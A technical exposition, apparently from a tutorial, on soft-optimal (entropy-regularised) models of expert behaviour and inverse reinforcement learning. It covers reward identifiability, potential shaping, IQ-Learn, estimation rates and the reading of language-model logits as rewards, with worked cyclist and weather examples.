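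The shape of the shock distribution matters little for common choices but a great deal for rare ones. With independent normal shocks of the same standard deviation, the cyclist's 73% becomes 71%. But if an expert with two options picks one of them once in 22,000 times, an observer who assumes Gumbel shocks at α = 1 infers that it is 10 points worse, while one who assumes normal shocks of the same standard deviation infers a gap of 7.1 points. Most tokens in a language model's vocabulary have very small probabilities at any given point, so the rewards inferred for them depend heavily on which distribution is assumed.

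### The cost of deciding

Choosing well also takes effort, and an agent may accept some poor choices to save effort. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient Computation of Optimal Actions*, modelled agents that are penalised for every departure from what would happen without control. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Thermodynamics as a Theory of Decision-Making with Information-Processing Costs*, applied the idea to decisions in general. An agent starts with default probabilities μ(a), perhaps its habits, and deliberation changes them to π(a). The penalty for this change is α times the KL divergence of π from μ. The best policy is therefore the one derived earlier for a KL penalty, with μ in place of the reference model.

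The KL divergence measures how far the agent has to narrow down its options. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three yes-or-no questions, and the divergence of a certain choice from the uniform default is log 8, or three times log 2. If the agent leaves some probability on the other options, it needs fewer questions on average. The temperature is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

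*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) derives a similar formula for an agent who does not know which option is better but can find out, subject to a penalty on information. Suppose one of the cyclist's routes is a minute faster each morning, and each route is equally likely to be the faster one. She decides how closely to check the traffic, and her choice can depend on the morning's conditions only as far as she has checked. The information she uses is measured by the average KL divergence between her choice probabilities under particular conditions and her overall probabilities, and α times this amount is subtracted from her expected reward. If the overall probabilities are held fixed, each set of conditions gives a separate KL-penalty problem with those probabilities as the default. The solution is therefore the same reweighting formula, with the added requirement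 that the default equal the average of the resulting choice probabilities.

Because the two routes are equally good on average, the cyclist's default is to choose each half the time, and the formula is an ordinary softmax. At α = 1, she picks the faster route on 73% of mornings. Compared with guessing, this saves her 0.23 minutes on average, while checking takes effort equivalent to 0.11 minutes. Finding out for certain would save 0.5 minutes but take effort equivalent to 0.69 minutes, so it would be worse than guessing.

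If one route is usually better, she may not check at all. When the road is faster on fewer than about 27% of mornings, her best plan at α = 1 is to always take the path, even on mornings when the road is faster. So in this version of the argument, some actions can have a probability of exactly zero, which the plain softmax never allows.

### Convenience

The soft-optimal model has practical advantages that don't depend on any of these accounts being true. It allows for occasional mistakes by the expert and gives exactly one policy for each reward. Because that policy varies smoothly with the reward, an algorithm can improve its estimate of the reward in small steps.

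Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, add that repeatedly increasing the log-likelihood leads to the best weights when the reward is a weighted sum of features. With deterministic transitions and α = 1, the log-probability of a trajectory is its total reward minus V(s₀). The total reward is linear in the weights, and V(s₀) is convex in them because it is the maximum over policies of expected reward plus entropy, which is linear in the weights for any one policy. The log-likelihood is therefore concave and has no lower local maximum where an algorithm could get stuck. The Boltzmann model lacks this guarantee because it uses ordinary optimal Q-values, which have kinks where a change in the weights makes a different later route the best one. These kinks can create several local maxima.

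The model also predicts well. The 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested several models on 7,403 trips that they had not used for fitting. Each model predicted the route between a known origin and destination:

| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% |
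| Maximum margin (an optimality-based method) | 75.3% |
| Boltzmann | 77.3% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% |

The maximum entropy model outperformed the Boltzmann model by a small but statistically significant margin. This is a reason to use it for predicting routes, but it does not explain why the drivers varied, since drivers with private information and drivers saving effort could have produced the same data.

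The convenience of the entropy-regularised model is not evidence that experts behave as it describes. Language models, for example, end in a softmax because it is easy to train, so they give positive probability even to tokens that no writer would use at that point in the text.

### What an unusual choice means

Only two of the arguments make claims about the expert that could be false: that the expert has private information, and that the expert is saving effort. The maximum entropy argument is about what the observer should believe, and the convenience argument is about what the observer can compute. The private-information argument is also partly about the observer, because an observer who recorded more of what the expert sees would have fewer shocks to explain.

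| Argument | Source of the randomness | Meaning of α | Meaning of a rare action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | The observer's ignorance | A unit, absorbed into the weights | Left open |
| Random utility | Facts only the expert knows | Spread of the shocks | The best choice at the time |
| Costly information | Saving effort | Price of information | Often a mistake |
| Convenience | Left open | A setting to tune | Left open |

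Private information and saved effort can explain the same behaviour and the same inferred Q-values, but the difference between them matters when someone acts on the inferred reward. Suppose an assistant learns the cyclist's Q-values of −9 and −10, with α = 1, and offers to choose her route. The assistant always picks the path, because it has the higher value. If her choices reflected private information, she is worse off, because the average value of her mornings falls from −8.69, when she could respond to the shocks, to −9. If she was saving effort and her default was a coin toss, she is better off. Her rides used to average −9.27, and the effort of deciding subtracted another 0.11, for a total of −9.38, which the assistant raises to −9.

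The arguments also differ on whether the most probable action is the best one. In a single choice with private information, the most probable action has the highest value on average, though another action is sometimes better. An agent with strong habits may usually take the worse action, just as the KL-penalised model in the earlier example gave the better of its two answers a probability of only 45% at α = 1.

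With several steps, the predictions can also differ. In the earlier example, the agent could choose A, which leads to one option worth 1, or B, which leads to two options worth 0.5 each. An agent that expects new private information after the first choice picks B 55% of the time, because it can then take the better of two options. An agent that saves effort, and whose default is to choose evenly among the available options at each step, gains nothing from a second option of equal worth and picks A 62% of the time.

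Both explanations are plausible for text. Suppose a language model completes "My favourite colour is" with "blue" four times as often as with "green", and "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" four times as often as with "Sydney". At α = 1, the softmax formula scores the more common word 1.39 points higher in both cases. But people who write "green" are probably right about their own tastes, while people who write "Sydney" have made a mistake. An observer cannot tell from the probabilities alone which explanation applies.

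An experiment could help identify why the cyclist makes errors. If she is saving effort, giving her more time or a free traffic report should make her choices more consistent. If she has private reasons, such as errands, extra time should change little. Observing the same people repeatedly would also help. If a population splits 73 to 27 because tastes differ, the same people will keep choosing the road. If the split comes from new random shocks each morning, each person will sometimes choose it.

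### Whether the temperature stays the same

Observers usually assume one temperature for all of an expert's choices. The maximum entropy argument gives no reason to doubt this, but only because it has no separate temperature. The observer fits one set of weights to the whole record, and the size of the weights determines how random the policy is. According to econirl's *Soft Bellman and DDC-MaxEnt Equivalence*, a documentation page for estimation software, the scale in the economists' model is likewise a normalisation unless outside information fixes it, so changing it only changes the units of the reward.

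That is harmless as long as the scale is the same everywhere, but nothing in the private-information argument implies that it is. If the observer starts recording the weather, fewer of the cyclist's reasons remain hidden and the inferred temperature falls, even though the cyclist has not changed. The temperature can also vary between situations in a single record, because the observer may know nearly everything relevant to one choice and very little about another.

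If an agent's choices are random because it is saving effort, the effect of higher stakes depends on how it limits that effort. Suppose the stakes double, so that the faster route saves two minutes instead of one. An agent that treats each unit of information as equivalent to a fixed loss of reward thinks harder, and its probability of choosing the faster route rises from 73% to 88%. An agent with a fixed amount of attention, perhaps because it is tired or short of time, chooses the faster route 73% of the time in both cases. In the softmax formula, this second agent's temperature has doubled along with the stakes, and an observer who held the temperature fixed would conclude that the stakes had not changed.

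The same error can affect rewards inferred from text. If people take more care over contracts than over chat messages, they choose words more consistently in contracts, so the right temperature for contracts is lower. An observer who uses one temperature for both will exaggerate how much wording matters to people in contracts relative to chat messages.

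## Working back from a policy to a reward

Suppose an observer accepts the soft-optimal model and has watched the expert long enough to know the probability of every action in every state. The observer also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the temperature α, but not the reward. The observer can solve for the reward using the same equations that give a policy from a reward, but this leaves one unknown number for every state.

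### The inversion formula

The soft-optimal policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α), so taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s). Since Q(s,a) is also r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], the reward must be

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the first term but not V, which depends on the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy reveals nothing about V. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, any γ below one and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward then makes that policy soft-optimal with v as its soft value:

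r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

There cannot be two such rewards, because the derivation above fixes the reward once π and v are given. To check that this one works, put it into the soft Bellman equations and try v as the solution. Q(s,a) becomes α log π(a|s) + v(s), and therefore

α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) = v(s) + α log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to one. So v solves the equations. With γ below one they have only one solution, by the contraction argument given earlier, so v is the soft value and exp((Q − v)/α) gives back π. If the process has a last step, backward induction leads to the same result, even with γ = 1.

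With n states and k actions in each, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves n free numbers, the values v(s).

In the earlier example, an agent chose between A, which leads to one final option, and B, which leads to two. It picked A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, and after B it picked each option equally often. The table shows the rewards recovered from this policy with α = γ = 1, first with v = 0 everywhere and then with the true soft values, which are 2.10 at the start, 1 after A and 1.69 after B.

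| | Probability | Reward if v = 0 | Reward if v is the true soft value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing A | 1/3 | −1.10 | −1.10 + 2.10 − 1 = 0 |
| Choosing B | 2/3 | −0.41 | −0.41 + 2.10 − 1.69 = 0 |
| The option after A | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Each option after B | 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 + 1.69 = 1 |

With v = 0, the rewards are just the log-probabilities. With the true soft values, the original rewards return.

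Both sets of rewards reproduce the policy. Under the log-probability rewards, the soft value is log 1 = 0 after A and log(½ + ½) = 0 after B, so the Q-values at the start are −1.10 and −0.41, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Under the original rewards, the Q-values are 1 and 1.69, which give the same probabilities. The two options after B tie under both sets, so each has probability ½. But the log-probability rewards describe an agent that likes choosing B for its own sake and likes B's options less than A's, while the original rewards describe an agent with no preferences.

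### Potential shaping

Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ only in their choice of v. If Φ is the first v minus the second, the second reward equals the first plus γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues extended it to soft-optimal agents. Shaping lowers both Q(s,a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so their difference stays the same, and therefore so does the policy. Adamczyk and colleagues combine this with the theorem of Cao and colleagues to conclude that in a given environment no other change to the reward leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged.

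The ambiguity is larger for perfectly optimal agents. Making a bad action slightly worse does not change their behaviour, but it makes a soft-optimal agent choose that action less often, so only the soft-optimal agent's action probabilities show how much better one action is than another.

Shaping does not affect comparisons between policies in the same environment. In the example, every path from start to finish has a total reward of −1.10 under the first set of rewards and 1 under the second, so all the totals shift by the same 2.10. Van der Laan and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, prove more generally that the difference in value between two policies that start from the same state is the same under every compatible reward, as long as the transitions and γ stay fixed. An observer who only wants to compare policies in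 the expert's own environment can therefore use α log π(a|s) as the reward without finding v. The right v matters for predicting behaviour in a different environment, or for saying which steps the expert cares about.

Letting the reward depend on where an action leads adds another ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow this, whereas Cao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and the action. The cyclist's reward of −4 for the first leg of the canal path could instead be −3 when she finds the bridge down and −7 when she finds it up. If the bridge is down on three mornings in four, both versions average −4 and predict the same rides. If it were up half the time, the first version would still average −4, but the second would average −5.

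### Why behaviour alone cannot refute the model

The theorem makes the soft-optimal model hard to test. As van der Laan and colleagues put it, "Any full-support policy admits a MaxEnt rationalization". A cyclist who picks her route by rolling a die is soft-optimal for some reward, and so is one who rides towards the office on odd dates and away from it on even dates, if the date is part of the state and she occasionally slips. A policy that never took some action would contradict the model, but we cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one using a finite record.

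If a soft-optimal model with an unrestricted reward perfectly fits the behaviour in one environment, that fit is no evidence that the expert maximises anything. Obermayer and Muckler met the same difficulty with control systems in 1965. Trying to learn the behavioural model from the same record makes the problem worse. Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner which prefers simple explanations always has degenerate solutions available when it infers both the reward and the behavioural model from one stream of behaviour.

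The model rules out some behaviour once the observer restricts the reward. Suppose the cyclist's three routes, the path, the road and the park, take 9, 10 and 12 minutes, and the observer assumes that she cares only about time. The road is one minute slower than the path, and the park is two minutes slower than the road, so at any temperature the log-odds of the road over the park must be twice the log-odds of the path over the road. If she takes the path 60% of the time and each of the others 20%, the log-odds of the path over the road are 1.10, so the log-odds of the road over the park should be 2.20, but they are 0. She is therefore not a soft-optimal agent who cares only about time. An observer who allows any reward can still fit the model to her choices by adding that she values riding through the park as much as saving two minutes.

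The test on Pittsburgh taxi data restricted the reward to a weighted sum of road features, so the accuracy of the model's predictions is evidence about the model and the features together.

The other ways to give the model content are to observe the expert in a changed environment and to get evidence about the reward from something other than the expert's observed behaviour, for example by asking the cyclist whether she likes the park.

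### Changing the environment

Q(s,a) combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later. An observer who sees the agent in only one environment sees only the combination, but altering γ or the transitions changes how much each part contributes. The table shows how often the agent in the example would choose B under each of the two reward sets.

| | Original rewards | Log-probability rewards |
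|---|---|---|
| As first observed, γ = 1 | 67% | 67% |
| γ = 0.5 | 59% | 67% |
| A now leads to the two options, B to the one | 33% | 67% |

The agent with log-probability rewards never changes its behaviour, because every state it can reach has a soft value of zero and future value therefore doesn't affect its choice of action. Cao and colleagues point out that methods which make an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward tacitly assume such a myopic expert.

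Observing the expert at both discount factors separates the effect of immediate reward from that of later value. At γ = 1, the log-odds of B over A are 0.69, the sum of the differences in immediate reward and later value. At γ = 0.5, an agent with the original rewards has log-odds of 0.35, the sum of the same immediate difference and half the later one. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the later difference is 0.69 and the immediate difference is zero.

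Cao and colleagues generalise this. Suppose two soft-optimal agents share a reward but face different discount factors or transitions, and the observer knows both policies. If the two environments differ enough, either no reward fits both agents, which refutes the model, or the reward is determined up to an added constant. The environments differ enough if a shaping term in one can equal a shaping term in the other only when at least one of the two potentials is the same in every state. The small example does not quite meet this condition, because every path consists of one choice and one final option. Adding a constant to all the final options never affects behaviour, so each of the two steps has its own free constant.

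In practice, environments that barely differ are of little use. With discount factors of 1 and 0.9 in the example, the observer divides the change in log-odds by 0.1 to get the later difference, so an error of 0.01 in that change becomes an error of 0.1. The observer must also assume that the reward stayed the same while the environment changed.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separated ambiguity that no experiment can remove, which they consider superficial, from ambiguity that comes from observing too few environments. If the observer can choose the environments freely, their algorithm finds a reward over d states to within ε using on the order of log(d/ε) environments. They did not assume entropy regularisation, so they can recover the reward only up to a shift and scaling. For a soft-optimal expert, two environments typically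 suffice because its action probabilities reveal more about the reward.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends these results to any number of experts and to other strongly convex regularisers. Predicting behaviour in a new environment requires a weaker condition than recovering the reward up to a constant. If part of the state is outside the experts' control, recovery can fail however many experts are observed. For example, an observer cannot learn from a cyclist's choice of routes that she loves sunshine if her riding does not affect the weather.

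### Restricting the reward

If the reward depends only on the state, all actions in a state earn the same immediate reward, so any difference in their probabilities must come from what happens afterwards. In the example, the log-odds of 0.69 at the start would therefore equal the difference in soft value between B and A. A state-only reward also rules out the log-probability rewards, because they differ between the two choices.

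Each state with several actions gives comparisons of this kind between the states those actions lead to. Cao and colleagues show that, with deterministic transitions, these comparisons determine the reward up to a constant exactly when they link all the states, directly or through a chain. The same paper also gives a test for whether a state-only reward exists. Many policies have none, because the observer has an equation for every action in every state but only one unknown per state.

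A deadline can also help if the reward does not change over time. On the last step, only a known final reward follows, so the expert's action probabilities directly show the differences in immediate reward. If the expert behaves differently in the same state earlier on, the difference must be due to what comes later. A single environment can then be enough, provided that the expert can reach every state in the same number of steps and that its actions sufficiently vary how long it spends in each one. Text generation does not satisfy these conditions, since a text of a given length can occur at only one step.

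### Fixing the reward by convention

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state, the anchor action. In a model of a shopper, it might be buying nothing, with a reward of zero. The inversion formula for the anchor action a₀ rearranges to

v(s) = r(s,a₀) + γE[v(s′)] − α log π(a₀|s),

which is one linear equation per state for one unknown per state. It has a unique solution when γ is below one, and the formula then gives the rewards of all the other actions. Kang and colleagues attribute this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

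The answer is unique, but it is the true reward only if the anchor rewards are true. In a variant of the example, the options after B are worth 3 each and the option after A is still worth 1, so the agent chooses B 94% of the time. If the observer sets the rewards for choosing A, for the option after A and for one of the options after B to zero, the only compatible reward gives 2 for choosing B and zero for everything else. This reward reproduces the behaviour exactly, but it assigns value to choosing B that comes from the options after it. If those options later moved from B to A, the agent would usually choose A, but the observer would predict that it still usually chooses B.

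Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general rule, which fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state instead of the reward of one action. The average can be set by convention, such as to zero, or taken from data. In a medical setting, the data could be records of how patients fared under standard care. When the average comes from data, the normalisation gives the observer outside evidence about the true reward.

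*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses a least-squares rule to choose among all compatible rewards. The rule selects the reward with the smallest average square over the states and actions that the expert visits. This choice is purely a convention, and the paper calls the result a canonical representative. In the original example, the rule selects a reward of zero everywhere, because an agent with no rewards would also pick B two times in three for the extra entropy. Someone who read that result as a measurement of preferences would conclude that the agent wants nothing, when each final option is really worth 1.

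None of these methods fixes the scale, because behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. Van der Laan and colleagues note that a wrong α still preserves the order of policies and the sign of every difference in reward. However, rewards recovered with a wrong α cannot be compared with anything in other units, such as money. An observer who knows one real difference in reward, such as the one minute between the cyclist's two routes, can work out the temperature and then the other differences.

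### Inverse soft Q-learning

The formulas so far assume that the observer already knows the policy. With limited data, the usual approach was the loop described earlier, which solves a whole reinforcement learning problem for every guess at the reward. The observer is looking for the reward under which the expert does best relative to the strongest competing policy, which means maximising over rewards and minimising over policies at the same time. Such training is often unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replaced it with a search over a single function, Q. With α = 1, it works as follows:

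1. For a fixed policy, every reward has exactly one soft Q-function, and every Q-function belongs to exactly one reward. One can therefore replace the reward in the objective with Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] and search over Q instead.
2. For a given Q, the best competing policy is the softmax of Q. This solves the inner problem with a formula, so no reinforcement learning loop is needed.
3. What remains is to maximise E[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), the first average is over the expert's data and s₀ is a starting state. The function φ is concave and sets a penalty on large rewards.
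4. After training, the policy is the softmax of Q, and the reward for a step from s to s′ is Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in Q, so every local maximum is a global maximum. This guarantee holds when Q is a table of numbers, but it does not carry over to the parameters of a neural network, which affect Q nonlinearly.

Without a penalty, the method reduces to behaviour cloning and gives no basis for choosing between the n-parameter family of rewards that fit equally well. This is because V(s) − γV(s′), averaged over the expert's discounted visits to each state, equals (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], as the later terms cancel. With no penalty, φ(x) = x, so the objective becomes the average of Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the log-probability of the expert's actions. One of the recommended penalties subtracts a multiple of the squared reward. As that multiple shrinks, the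 solution approaches the compatible reward with the smallest average square. This matches the convention of Belomestny and colleagues, except in how it weights the states.

IQ-Learn imitated a simulated walking humanoid very well from a single demonstration, scoring 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the best of three earlier methods. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the rewards it recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. This correlation is encouraging, but the expert's behaviour could not have guaranteed it, because shaped versions of the reward fit that behaviour equally well. Garg and colleagues warn that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which prevents simple transfer to new settings.

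Kang and colleagues object that the estimated Q may not satisfy the Bellman equation, and that computing a reward from it is therefore invalid. Any Q does satisfy the soft Bellman equation for the reward computed from it, but that reward may not be the expert's.

### Estimating the reward from limited data

Kang and colleagues build the anchor action into the training objective. They minimise the negative log-probability of the expert's actions plus the squared error in the Bellman equation at the anchor action. Minimising the first term alone is imitation, which any of the shaped solutions achieves. The second term selects one of these solutions. Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is strictly easier than recovering the reward.

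The method does not need an estimate of the transition probabilities, which is hard to obtain when there are many states. Each record shows only one next state, so chance inflates the squared error, and the method corrects for this with an inner maximisation. The objective is not convex, but it has a weaker property that still guarantees that gradient steps converge to the global optimum. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N observations. The method requires a soft-optimal expert and known anchor rewards, and it recovers rewards only in states that the expert visits.

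Van der Laan and colleagues split the task into standard classification and regression problems. First, a classifier estimates the expert's policy, and its log-probabilities serve as the reward with v = 0. A series of regressions then estimates the total reward from choosing actions according to the normalisation's weights, which gives the shift in v needed to satisfy the normalisation. The data must cover the actions that the normalisation uses and the states they lead to.

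The method uses transitions from every action, while the earlier DeepPQR used only those from the anchor action. In simulations with 2,500 trajectories, raising the number of actions from 5 to 40 cut the number of anchor observations from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5. Another simulation, with 20 actions, added a second dataset that recorded outcomes but not actions. With 5,000 trajectories of this kind, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the same method using only an anchor. The simulated experts followed the assumed model, so these results give little evidence of how the method would work on people.

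Rare actions are a problem for all such methods because the reward depends on the logarithm of a probability. If an action's true probability is one in 10,000 and the policy estimate is one in 1,000, the estimate is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the inferred reward at α = 1 is off by 2.3. The error bound of van der Laan and colleagues grows as the smallest probability shrinks, and Belomestny and colleagues assume a lower limit on all probabilities.

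Belomestny and colleagues also study how fast any method could learn. They assume that α and γ are known, that the expert's recorded behaviour soon stops depending on its starting point, and that Q-values vary smoothly with a state described by d numbers. The squared error then falls with the amount of data N like N^(−2β/(2β + d)), where β measures the smoothness. They prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. With β = 1, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data when d = 1 and 64 times as much when d = 10. The upper bound concerns the least-squares representative, so even unlimited data would lead to the conventional reward, which is not necessarily the true one.

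The reward can be learned much faster if it is a weighted sum of a few features. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that, with n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights and the excess KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's both fall like 1/n. Earlier guarantees for comparable measures of imitation gave 1/√n, so a hundredfold increase in data now reduces the bound a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, with deterministic transitions and a correct model, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

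The main assumption is that every change in the weights changes the behaviour. This rules out features that can be combined into a potential-shaping term, so the restriction on the reward removes the ambiguity before estimation begins. The guarantee still holds if no reward in the class explains the expert's behaviour, but the estimate then converges to the best-fitting weights, which may not describe what the expert wants.

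Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also explain that the maximise-and-minimise approach is equivalent to maximum likelihood when data is unlimited, and on any finite sample when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, the two can disagree on a finite sample because of luck. If the drawbridge was down unusually often while the observer was watching, the cyclist's trips took less time than they normally would, given her choices. Maximum likelihood uses only her choices, while the maximise-and-minimise approach matches her average travel time and so attributes some of the luck to her preferences. The advantage of the maximise-and-minimise approach is that it remains a convex problem, which maximum likelihood generally does not. It is still unknown whether any method for random transitions can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

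## Reading next-token probabilities as a reward

Anyone who can run a language model knows its whole policy, so the only unknown in the inversion formula is the soft value V. Li and colleagues propose computing V from the model's logits, which gives a reward for every token without further training. A response's total reward is α times its log-probability plus a constant, but the rewards of its individual tokens depend on a number that training does not determine.

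### Text as a decision process

In the token-level decision process, where each action appends a token to the text, transitions involve no chance, so the soft Bellman equation needs no expectation over next states. Li and colleagues give every response the same length H by padding short ones after the end token. Without a discount, the equation is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′),

with V = 0 once the response is over.

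In text generation, the state also includes every token so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to "The color of the sky is", whereas the cyclist can reach the office by two routes. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) note in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that generation therefore never visits the same state twice.

The reward is harder to recover because the states form a tree. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state does not help here, though it is enough to recover the reward in some environments. Every text after the prompt results from exactly one choice of token, so a reward for the state is as flexible as a reward for the action. The soft value of each possible text can therefore still be any number.

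### Logits as Q-values

Let f(s,a) be the logit for token a after text s. Li and colleagues write the model's policy as a softmax of f/α, so that

log π(a|s) = (f(s,a) − V(s))/α, with V(s) = α log Σ exp(f(s,a)/α).

An ordinary network applies its softmax at temperature 1, so for any other α, its logits must be multiplied by α before they are used as f.

Next-token prediction maximises the sum of log π(a|s) over the training text, which equals the sum of f(s,a) − V(s). As shown earlier, inverse soft Q-learning without a penalty on rewards reduces to the same objective with Q in place of f, because the other soft values cancel along each response. The same logits therefore maximise both objectives.

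Li and colleagues conclude that a trained model's logits are Q-values, and obtain what they call the endogenous reward:

r(s,a) = f(s,a) − V(s′) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Several of their equations are misprinted, with the whole exponential divided by α, as exp(Q)/α, instead of only Q, as exp(Q/α). Their definition of V is correct. The two versions agree at α = 1. At α = 0.5, Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 have a soft value of 2.07, but the misprinted formula gives 1.55, which is impossible because a soft value is never below the largest Q-value.

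In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved the same equivalence in parallel for supervised fine-tuning. They state the conditions more explicitly: deterministic transitions, no discount, no penalty on rewards, and a soft value of zero at the end. The discount matters because ordinary training gives every token in a response the same weight, whereas inverse soft Q-learning with γ = 0.95 would give the hundredth token only 0.6% of the weight of the first. This difference affects a network because it uses the same parameters for every context. It would not affect a model that could fit each context separately.

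The missing penalty matters more, because without it the equivalence does not single out any reward. Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that if the penalty is strongly convex, the error in the reward is at most 1/μ times the error in how often the policy visits each state and action, where μ measures how strongly the penalty curves. They take this to mean that the reward is at least as stable as the policy. But the equivalence with fine-tuning does not need a penalty, whereas this theorem does.

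Another problem is that the proof assumes the learner's behaviour exactly matches the expert's at the solution. Nothing then offsets the penalty, so the solution must be the reward with the smallest penalty. If the penalty is the squared size of the reward, the solution is the zero reward, whatever the expert did. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust a reward read from a fine-tuned model.

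### The total for a response

Adding up the endogenous reward over a response makes the intermediate values cancel, as in any deterministic and undiscounted process:

total reward = α log π(response|prompt) + V(prompt).

Suppose a model with a tiny vocabulary answers "How is the weather?" in exactly two tokens, with α = 1. For the first token, "Very" has a logit of 1 and "Rather" has a logit of 0, so the soft value of the prompt is log(e + 1) = 1.31. After "Very", the logits for "warm", "cold" and "wet" are 2, 1 and 0, which gives a soft value of 2.41. The reward for "Very" is its logit minus that soft value, 1 − 2.41 = −1.41. The reward for "warm" is its logit, 2, because the answer ends there. The total is 0.59. "Very warm" has a probability of 49% and so a log-probability of −0.72, and adding the prompt's soft value of 1.31 also gives 0.59.

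V(prompt) is the same for every response to a prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks these responses in order of their probability. Li and colleagues describe the policy as handling generation and the logits as handling evaluation. For whole responses, however, the evaluation adds no information to the probability of generating them. Li and colleagues write that a response that occurs often in the training data gets a higher reward.

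The cancellation needs a soft value of zero after the last token. Li and colleagues instead set the Q-values there to zero, which strictly gives a soft value of α log|A|, where |A| is the vocabulary size. This subtracts the same constant from every response, so it doesn't affect comparisons. A network also computes logits for what might follow the end token. Using the soft value of those logits when implementing the formula would change the ranking, because it generally differs between responses.

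Rewards cannot be compared between prompts, because V(prompt) can differ. This affects a common way to grade an answer with a language model, which is to append a question such as "Is the answer correct?" and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Li and colleagues present this method as a special case of their formula, with "Yes" as a one-token response. But the answer being graded is part of the prompt, so two answers can have different values of V(prompt), which do not cancel.

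The log-odds of "Yes" over "No" avoid the problem because both words follow the same prompt. If the two words have nearly all the probability, the log-odds rank answers in almost the same order as the probability of "Yes". The practice can therefore be reasonable, but the cancellation argument does not justify it.

### What training leaves open

Adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the softmax unchanged. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do logits of 7, 6 and 5. Both sets fit the training text equally well, but the soft value is 2.41 for the first and 7.41 for the second. Adding 5 to the logits therefore moves 5 points of endogenous reward from the token before the state to the token after it.

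The table shows how the weather example changes when only the logits after "Very" change. The logits for "warm", "cold" and "wet" after "Rather" stay at 0, 2 and 1. The last column uses log-probabilities as rewards, which is equivalent to setting every soft value to zero.

| | Logits 2, 1, 0 after "Very" | Logits 7, 6, 5 after "Very" | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very" | −1.41 | −6.41 | −0.31 |
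| "warm" after "Very" | 2 | 7 | −0.41 |
| Total for "Very warm" | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.72 |
| "Rather" | −2.41 | −2.41 | −1.31 |
| "cold" after "Rather" | 2 | 2 | −0.41 |
| Total for "Rather cold" | −0.41 | −0.41 | −1.72 |
| Difference between totals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"Very warm" scores exactly one point higher than "Rather cold" in every column. The rewards for the opening tokens are less reliable, because "Very" scores one point higher than "Rather" in the first column and four points lower in the second, although the model behaves identically in both. Anyone who uses these token rewards to find the good and bad steps in a response is partly measuring an arbitrary offset.

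In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the endogenous reward to train models on reasoning tasks. They claim that the offset is not arbitrary and that the reward is unique, because the softmax has to normalise over the vocabulary at every step, which anchors the potential function. But normalisation only makes the probabilities sum to one, which is true of both sets of logits. The logits determine V uniquely, but the training text does not determine the logits.

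The paper's appendix gives the gradient of the training loss with respect to a token's logit. At α = 1, it equals the model's probability for that token minus the token's frequency in the data. Both the probabilities and the frequencies sum to one over the vocabulary, so the gradients sum to zero. Training raises some logits relative to others, but the data never favours raising or lowering all of them together.

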